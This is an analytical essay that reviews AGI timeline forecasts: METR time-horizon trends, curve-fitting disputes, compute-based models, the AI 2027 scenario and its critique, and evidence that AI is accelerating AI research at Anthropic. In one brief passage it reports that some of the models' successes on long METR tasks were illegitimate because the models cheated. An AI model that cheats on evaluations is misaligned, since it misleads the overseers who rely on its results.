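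| Endpoint | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.8 | 27 months (May 2028) | 14 months (April 2027) |
| 125 working years | 14.3 | 100 months (June 2034) | 52 months (June 2030) |

The second endpoint is 1,500 times as long as the first, but it adds only 38 months at the faster rate and 74 at the slower one. The growth rate also matters a great deal when the endpoint is distant, since an AI that is 14.3 doublings away arrives 48 months sooner at the faster rate. GPT-6 Astra has kept up with the faster rate so far. Going from tasks that take a 40-hour week in September 2026 to tasks that take a working month requires about two more doublings, which at that rate again gives April 2027.

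Neither endpoint is AGI, and one could reasonably place AGI much further along this scale or much nearer. People can work on a project for as long as it takes, so arguably an AGI should have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so on this view the horizon has to start growing superexponentially at some point before AGI arrives, and we can't infer when from the current doubling time.

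Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, suggests in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the endpoint could be much nearer. She points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but teams routinely divide up projects lasting months. Most long software projects may therefore amount to many tasks of a few weeks each. If so, AIs that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some of them acting as managers. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if 80 hours were enough, the length of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete 50% of the time would need to double only once more.

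### Four curves that fit equally well

The formula also assumes that growth stays exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) tests this assumption with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Moss tried four curves for the growth of ability over time, and all four fitted the data about equally well. The table gives the average dates on which each curve reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% ranges in brackets.

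| Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Superexponential (quadratic) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Mildly superexponential (power law) | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
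| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

All three dates for a one-month horizon are later than the April 2027 date calculated above at the faster rate, partly because Moss's data ended with GPT-5.2, before Opus 4.6. The differences between the curves matter more. The exponential and quadratic curves reach a one-month horizon 10 months apart and a 125-year horizon 31 months apart, and the levelling curve may never reach either horizon.

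A METR researcher replied that the chart goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and expected only exponential or slightly superexponential growth to fit well over the whole period. Moss then added the older models and still found little difference between the four fits. But growth speeds up noticeably around mid-2024, and no single smooth curve fits that change well.

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because METR treated all tasks of the same length as equally hard. METR's researchers answered that they fit each curve to every attempt at every task, so differences in difficulty already make the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. Moss admitted describing METR's method wrongly, but wasn't convinced that it fully accounts for differences in difficulty. For one recent model, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's was 5 minutes. A statistician who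 works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's were short because they were based on a mix of measured and guessed task lengths.

The past data fit all four curves, so a forecaster needs some other reason to choose among them. One reason to expect faster growth is that AI may be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that this was probably happening at Anthropic.

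### A curve that was supposed to level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau was just as plausible as further exponential growth. They also presented the work at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off. They dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025, so on their curve growth had already begun to slow.

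Later models have exceeded the maximum this curve implies. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve fits the recent models closely, so its final height can't be much more than four and a half hours. Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, a result METR had published seven weeks before the paper appeared, and Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours.

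The way Ge and colleagues measured errors helps to explain why their curve bent so early. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits a line to its logarithm. Suppose one curve predicts 18 seconds for GPT-3 when the measured horizon is 9, and another predicts 177 minutes for a recent model when the measured horizon is 162. The first curve is wrong by a factor of two and the second by less than 10%, but the second curve's squared error is 10,000 times as large. The last few models therefore almost entirely determine the shape of Ge and colleagues' curve. METR had also warned that the early part of a sigmoid looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

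Ge and colleagues also built a model in which a language model's horizon is the product of its basic ability and the boost from reasoning training, each following its own sigmoid. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential curve until July 2026 and then falls below it. Extending a seven-month doubling from GPT-5 gives about 8 hours for September 2026, so their prediction would have been lower still. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was in fact about a week. The forecast of a slowdown was badly wrong, and even the seven-month trend was far too slow.

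Ge and colleagues had said that they weren't trying to make a rigorous forecast, and that continued exponential growth was plausible too. Although their curves failed, part of their argument still holds. They proved that if several technologies multiply one another's effects and each eventually levels off, the total can look exponential for as long as new ones keep arriving, and it levels off after the last. Demski similarly attributed the history of language models to new training methods. Anyone who extends METR's line is therefore assuming that reasoning still has a lot of room to improve or that developers will keep finding something to add to it. In 2026, developers evidently either improved reasoning further or found something to add to it.

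### Forecasts made before the results

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Growth might have sped up recently, so Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

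Within weeks METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the faster rate, so the 12-hour estimate is very rough. Cotra was more impressed by the individual results. METR had 19 tasks that it thought would take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. In March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

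METR's November figure of about a working week is far above Cotra's January median and close to the top of the range. It is well below 100 hours, though developers have released stronger models since September. If task length doubled every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's level, it would reach about 85 hours by the end of December. Cotra's January forecast stayed close to the long-run trend and was too low, while the revised forecast may turn out somewhat too high.

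Another forecast from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, noted that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which includes the training on checkable problems that Demski described. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of that budget. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, though the reason for expecting one still applies to 2027.

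### How well METR can measure long tasks

The time horizons of the latest models depend on the longest tasks, where METR's data is weakest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) used only about 230 tasks, which ranged from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. The statistician who replied to Moss said that METR had timed people on only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. METR relied on estimates for the others. It found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and that the longest estimates are probably too long on average. One very uncertain calculation suggests that correcting these overestimates would cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%.

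A handful of tasks can also greatly change a model's measured horizon. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR thought the model was probably just very good at that type of task. Metavert adds that when METR reviewed successes on tasks of over eight hours, it found that at least 16% were illegitimate, for instance because the model had cheated.

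Failing easy tasks can raise a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed the results for Opus 4.6 so that it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though a model with those results would be strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% success at a longer task length.

These problems affect the horizons far more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task is half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves and the growth rate stays the same. When the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast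 by only about four months. The growth rate would be wrong only if the errors were larger for longer tasks. That could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

A steady doubling time doesn't show that ability grows steadily, because a doubling may represent more progress at one length than at another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they get longer for people. They estimate that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. If their estimates are right, recent models have improved more than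 the growth in their horizons suggests, because those horizons kept growing quickly past 30 minutes.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI, including the time horizon, has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. This is a serious problem for the scale premise when extending the line to tasks of months or years. The difficulty of long projects may rise slowly with their length if they are mostly collections of shorter tasks, as Cotra suggests, or quickly if they depend on working with other people, which METR's self-contained tasks leave out.

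### Research tasks inside OpenAI

METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and has never claimed that a long horizon on its own tasks means an equally long one at work. It has found that AI does worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

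OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, reported figures on a much larger scale for how often the company's agents completed research tasks that its staff gave them. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

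Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be right, because an agent can complete some multi-day tasks and still fail at more than half of the shorter ones people give it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) takes OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google as proof that the famous charts are misleading. He compares 80% horizons inside the two companies with METR-style horizons that forecasters estimate from a model's score on Epoch AI's index. For the same models, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The best model available on 1 September had an estimated horizon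 of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam lists three replies from critics. One is that Epoch AI's index may be a poor way to estimate a METR horizon, but METR's direct measurement doesn't help the critics much. If the eightfold gap between 50% and 80% horizons still holds, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of a working week implies an 80% horizon of five hours, which is still 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. This could explain why the ratio is 133 for the best model and only 33 for the same model, but it can't explain the ratio of 33.

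The third reply is that some of the tasks may be impossible, and this could explain a lot. METR's tasks have clear instructions and can be completed, whereas a researcher may ask an agent for something impossible. Suppose 15% of the tasks inside OpenAI are impossible. To complete 80% of all tasks, the agents would then have to complete 94% of the possible ones. On a curve with a β of 2/3, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of eight but the 50% horizon by only about 40%, so comparing 50% horizons is fairer. OpenAI's 46% suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours, and METR's 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is 13 to 20 times as long.

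If the horizons for real work and METR's tasks grow at the same rate, the gap only delays the date. At 3.6 months per doubling, real work would be about 14 months behind METR's tasks with a sixteenfold gap and 18 months behind with a 33-fold gap. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict.

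OpenAI's results for two-to-four-hour tasks suggest otherwise. In METR's formula, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h / t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon. Between March and October, OpenAI's odds rose about 2.9-fold, from 0.30 to 0.85. If β is 2/3, the horizon grew about 4.8-fold in those seven months, doubling roughly every three months. If β is 1, which makes the curve steeper, it doubled every four and a half months. Both are close to METR's figure. Naam can still be right about the 80% horizon if most of the improvement came before June, or if the agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. The tasks may also have changed. Researchers may give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the progress. They may also have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it.

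## Forecasts from research inputs when AI speeds up research

Every extrapolation discussed so far has measured progress per year, but AI improves because companies spend money on computers, researchers and, increasingly, AI that does some of the research. Many forecasters therefore measure past progress against these inputs instead of years. They estimate how much input AGI needs and when developers will have supplied it.

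### Growing inputs and missing ones

Carl Shulman, who helped with the reply to Hanson, argues that AGI is unusually likely to arrive now. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* quotes an interview in which he says that developers have been increasing computing power four times as fast as they did for most of AI's history, so they are moving quickly through the range of inputs that AGI might need.

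Suppose AGI needs between 1 and 20 further tenfold increases in computing power, with each number equally likely. Each increase then has a 5% chance of being the one that is enough. If a tenfold increase takes five years, the chance of AGI is about 1% a year, and if it takes 15 months, the chance is about 4% a year. By the same reasoning, the yearly chance will fall if growth slows before AGI arrives. Growth has to slow eventually, because spending on computers can't outgrow the economy for long.

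Benson-Tilsen replies that this works only if every necessary input is growing, and he is mainly concerned with original ideas. Most new AI researchers scale up, apply or vary existing ideas, and many of them think alike, so hiring more of them adds few original ideas. Extra people also help little when one insight has to come before the next.

Shulman answers that with enough computing power, researchers could run a huge simulated evolution and find AGI without understanding it. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees, but doesn't think this could happen soon. He expects the first attempts to produce nothing interesting, and he suspects that shortcuts that made the simulation feasible would also remove something evolution needed. Evolution also takes many successive generations, and adding computers doesn't shorten that sequence much.

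Benson-Tilsen's objection is hard to test because nobody can count the ideas that are still missing. But it shows that a forecast from inputs still needs the completeness premise. Counting computing power instead of years improves the rate premise but leaves open whether computing power is what AI lacks.

### Two models from before ChatGPT

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra took the amount of computation it would need from biology. The lowest estimate was what a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10^24 operations. The highest was what all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41. Most of the weight went to estimates in between, based on training a neural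 network about as powerful as a brain. The model then compared this requirement with

effective computation = dollars spent × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

Transformative AI becomes affordable when effective computation reaches the requirement. Cotra's median date was about 2050.

Training GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 operations, so the requirement was between ten and 10^18 times as much. If effective computation grew tenfold a year, developers would reach it in 1 to 18 years, so the model has an endpoint but a very uncertain one. Developers have already passed the lowest estimate, which now looks too low unless a model like GPT-4 counts as transformative.

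Scott Alexander later checked Cotra's other assumptions in a retrospective, which is quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. He found that Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation, and so had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve by 30% a year, mainly on the evidence of one paper about image recognition. It improved by 200% a year. Over six years, that compounds to a factor of about 730, compared with about 5 at the rate Cotra expected.

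An error of that size can change a forecast by several years. Suppose that AGI needed 12 more tenfold increases in effective computation after GPT-3, and that the computing power used for training grew fourfold a year. AGI would then take nearly 17 years if algorithms improved by 30% a year, but 11 if they improved by 200% a year. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast to about 2040.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, took a different approach in 2021. Davidson deliberately ignored what AI could do and asked only what to infer from the fact that people had been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success. The calculation generalises Laplace's rule of succession. If the first attempt had a 1 in N chance and n attempts have failed, then

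chance of success in the next m attempts = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule would have given even odds of AGI in the first year of research. Davidson thought a first-year chance of about 1 in 300 was more sensible. If each year counts as one attempt, 64 attempts had failed by 2020. On Davidson's figure, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 was then 16/379, or about 4%.

Davidson also counted each percentage increase in total research, or in computation, as an attempt, which can change the answer a lot. Suppose inputs grew tenfold every ten years for the past 60 years and will grow tenfold every two and a half years for the next 15. The next 15 years would then contain six tenfold increases, as many as the past 60. If N equals the number of attempts so far, the chance of success in the next 15 years is about 11% if each year counts as an attempt, and about a third if each tenfold increase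 does.

Davidson combined the different versions and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with reasonable assumptions giving anything from 1% to 18%. We can't score that forecast yet. Its main weakness is that nothing AI has achieved since 2021, short of AGI itself, could raise the estimate. Davidson meant it as a starting point to be adjusted using other evidence, and the evidence since then has been unusually strong.

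### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

Cotra and Davidson treated research as something people do, whereas *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes what might happen once AI does it. In the scenario, AI learns to write all of a company's code, then takes over its research, and becomes far more capable than people within months. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, still considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median had moved to 2028. Other members had later medians, so the scenario was closer to a fast case than to a best guess.

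The group also published a model of when AI would become a *superhuman coder*, able to do any programming task that a company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods went as follows:

1. Start from the time horizon at 80% success, which was then 15 minutes and doubling every four and a half months.
2. Choose a curve. The main options were exponential growth and superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.
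3. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would have. One forecaster chose a month and a half of work and another chose ten years.
4. Shorten the wait to allow for AI speeding up research, then add some months for the AI to become fast and cheap.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with different plausible numbers, which gives a range of dates.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, then even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The table shows how this affects the forecast, without the adjustments in step 4.

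| Horizon at the start | Horizon required | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, an AI that could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would become a superhuman coder only eight months later than one that could do tasks lasting 15 minutes. Titotal also objected that the group had little evidence for its 10% figure and had not allowed for uncertainty in it. Another superexponential curve fitted METR's data just as well but gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030, when the group's type of curve had already reached infinity.

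Titotal also found mistakes in the rest of the model. The model's formula for how much AI speeds up research, when applied to past years, implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had guessed that AI was adding only 3 to 30%. In the second method, the group fitted a curve to scores on a research engineering benchmark, but the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses instead of the curve's result.

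The group paid titotal $500 and agreed that the backwards result came from a bug. Fixing the bug made the forecast date nine months later. After corrections from titotal and another critic, the model's median date for a superhuman coder, using Eli Lifland's numbers, moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

However, the group defended the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight, partly because exponential growth can never reach the infinite horizon that a sufficiently capable AI should have. Lifland also argued that moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more skill at planning and correcting mistakes, which is useful in all long projects, whereas moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes a lot of separate knowledge.

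The group replied to the nanosecond objection that an AI with a much shorter horizon would also be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer. That is correct, since on the curve in the table an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling. But the reply doesn't address the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With 5% instead, an AI starting from 15 minutes reaches a ten-year horizon in 51 months, and with 15% it takes 28 months.

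Titotal concluded that people should not base important decisions on such a model. The group answered that people have to decide anyway. Someone choosing whether to spend years at law school is assuming something about when AGI will arrive, even if they never estimate a date. The need to decide is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't make any particular model accurate.

### Measuring how much AI helps

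By August 2026 the group preferred another measure, partly because nobody could say what time horizon an AI needs before it can replace programmers. *Uplift* is the number of times faster people work with AI than without it. The group used it to forecast the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. If uplift is now u, the excess over 1 doubles every D months, and an Automated Coder needs an uplift of U, then

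T = D × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The formula gives 21 months, or about May 2028.

The endpoint here is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the starting point is much harder to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, while an earlier METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a starting uplift of 4 gives a forecast of 13 months, and 1.04 gives 44 months.

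The group's full model adds a feedback loop. As AI gets better at coding and then at *research taste*, which is judgement about which experiments are worth running, research speeds up and AI improves faster. The model also includes growth in computing power and the number of human researchers. The forecasters then adjust the results for things the model may have missed. For example, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. All these forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down.

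The table follows the two main forecasters' median dates. The milestones differ, so we can't treat every change as a change of mind.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI rapidly improving AI (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
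| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Later |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why its forecast moved earlier. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR published a better set of tasks and measured new models. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months, and it was based on his judgement of the endpoint rather than a measurement.

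### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

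The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

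Part of the evidence for acceleration is in models that Anthropic hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but that the internal models make this reading untenable.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation. But METR thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. Without human help, AI also couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training.

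Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also disclosed that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

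We therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual. One reason to trust it is that METR's staff had not expected the result. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

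*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if overall progress has doubled in speed, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms, and AI has mainly sped up the work on algorithms. If computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple economic model in which labour and computers matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

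Cotra put the increase at four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty. It probably has to be higher by now, perhaps ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff say that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close, but self-reports like this are weak evidence by themselves. A commenter discussing an analysis by Kwa gave the example of people who spend half their time on work other than coding. If that work is a bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double their output. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it measures how much the models improved, not how fast people wrote code.

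### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would probably arrive in 2027. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would exceed AGI, so on their view AGI is at least as likely by then.

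They estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This fits METR's figures, because 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. They then used several methods to estimate a date from this speedup.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
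| Growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Employees' reports of uplift, continued exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree well, but the methods are far from independent. Several methods rely on data from Anthropic or reports from its employees, and METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the forecasters. If progress at Anthropic has sped up less than METR thinks, several of the dates will be too early.

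The earliest date, February, is also questionable because it comes from the few simulations that correctly predicted a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. In August, even the model version with Kokotajlo's numbers, the most aggressive of the group's, had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance. Someone who had been 90% confident in the model, and 10% confident in a rival that gave the speed-up a 40% chance, should now be only about 47% confident in the original. The simulations that predicted the speed-up may have done so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusions.

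Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose the next normal year's worth of progress takes six months, and each step makes the next twice as fast. The steps take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 12 months. If each step makes the next only 25% faster, the total approaches 30 months, and if only 5% faster, it approaches ten and a half years. If good ideas become harder to find faster than AI improves at finding them, progress slows down instead. The superexponential curve in AI 2027 uses the same mathematics, and titotal's objection about sensitivity applies equally here.

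Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who made a major update in response to METR's report was probably right to do so, but had made a mistake beforehand. Company insiders had been saying for some time that AI would soon automate research. The AI Futures Project had noted these predictions in early 2026 but given them only a little weight.

A good forecaster revises forecasts, but other people shouldn't be able to predict the direction. The group passes this test better than researchers who always put AGI about the same number of years away, since in 2025 it moved its dates later and in 2026 it moved them earlier. Lifland's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from 55% to 30% because critics had found errors in the model, not because anything had happened in AI, so that revision does show a fault. The early 2026 revision was mostly ordinary learning from new measurements. The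 November revision involved both learning and a fault, because the group learned something important that Anthropic had kept private and to which its model had given a very low probability.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Unlike METR's assessment a month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

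In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called *recursive self-improvement* a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors.

These statements don't strictly contradict each other. AI can help with every stage of building a model and the whole process can still take about as long as before, if people spend the time they save waiting for experiments or checking the AI's work. The two accounts also served different purposes. A large speed-up would have counted as a risk in the October safety report, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining the company's success. More frequent releases don't show whether research has sped up, since a company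 can release models more often without improving them faster.

A modest speed-up would also be hard to see. Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. Over six months, normal progress would add 7.5 points, and progress 1.3 times as fast would add just under 10. One unusually good or bad model could hide that difference. Google's finding is therefore compatible with a speed-up near the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, but much harder to reconcile with a doubling. Anthropic may really be further ahead in automating its research. Until Google allows an assessment like METR's, or Anthropic publishes the evidence it withheld, a forecaster shouldn't assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

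### The last five years and the next five

Progress over the last five years understates what to expect from the next five if AI is speeding up research, but overstates it if other inputs run short. Both conditions can hold at once. Suppose that AI advanced by one unit a year over the last five years, with half of that progress coming from growing computing power and half from better algorithms, and that AGI is another eight units away.

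| From now on | Progress in five years | Time to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5 units | 8 years |
| AI triples the rate of algorithmic progress | 10 units | 4 years |
| AI triples it, but computing power stops growing | 7.5 units | 5.3 years |
| Computing power stops growing and AI doesn't help | 2.5 units | 16 years |

Every row fits the same five years of history. The third row is probably too optimistic, because researchers also use computers to test new algorithms, so a shortage of computing power would slow both halves of the work. A forecaster can watch for such a shortage by tracking spending on chips and how long researchers wait for their experiments. The shortage of ideas that Benson-Tilsen worries about is harder to watch for. If AGI needs ideas that neither people nor AI are close to having, researchers could cover all eight units and still not have AGI.
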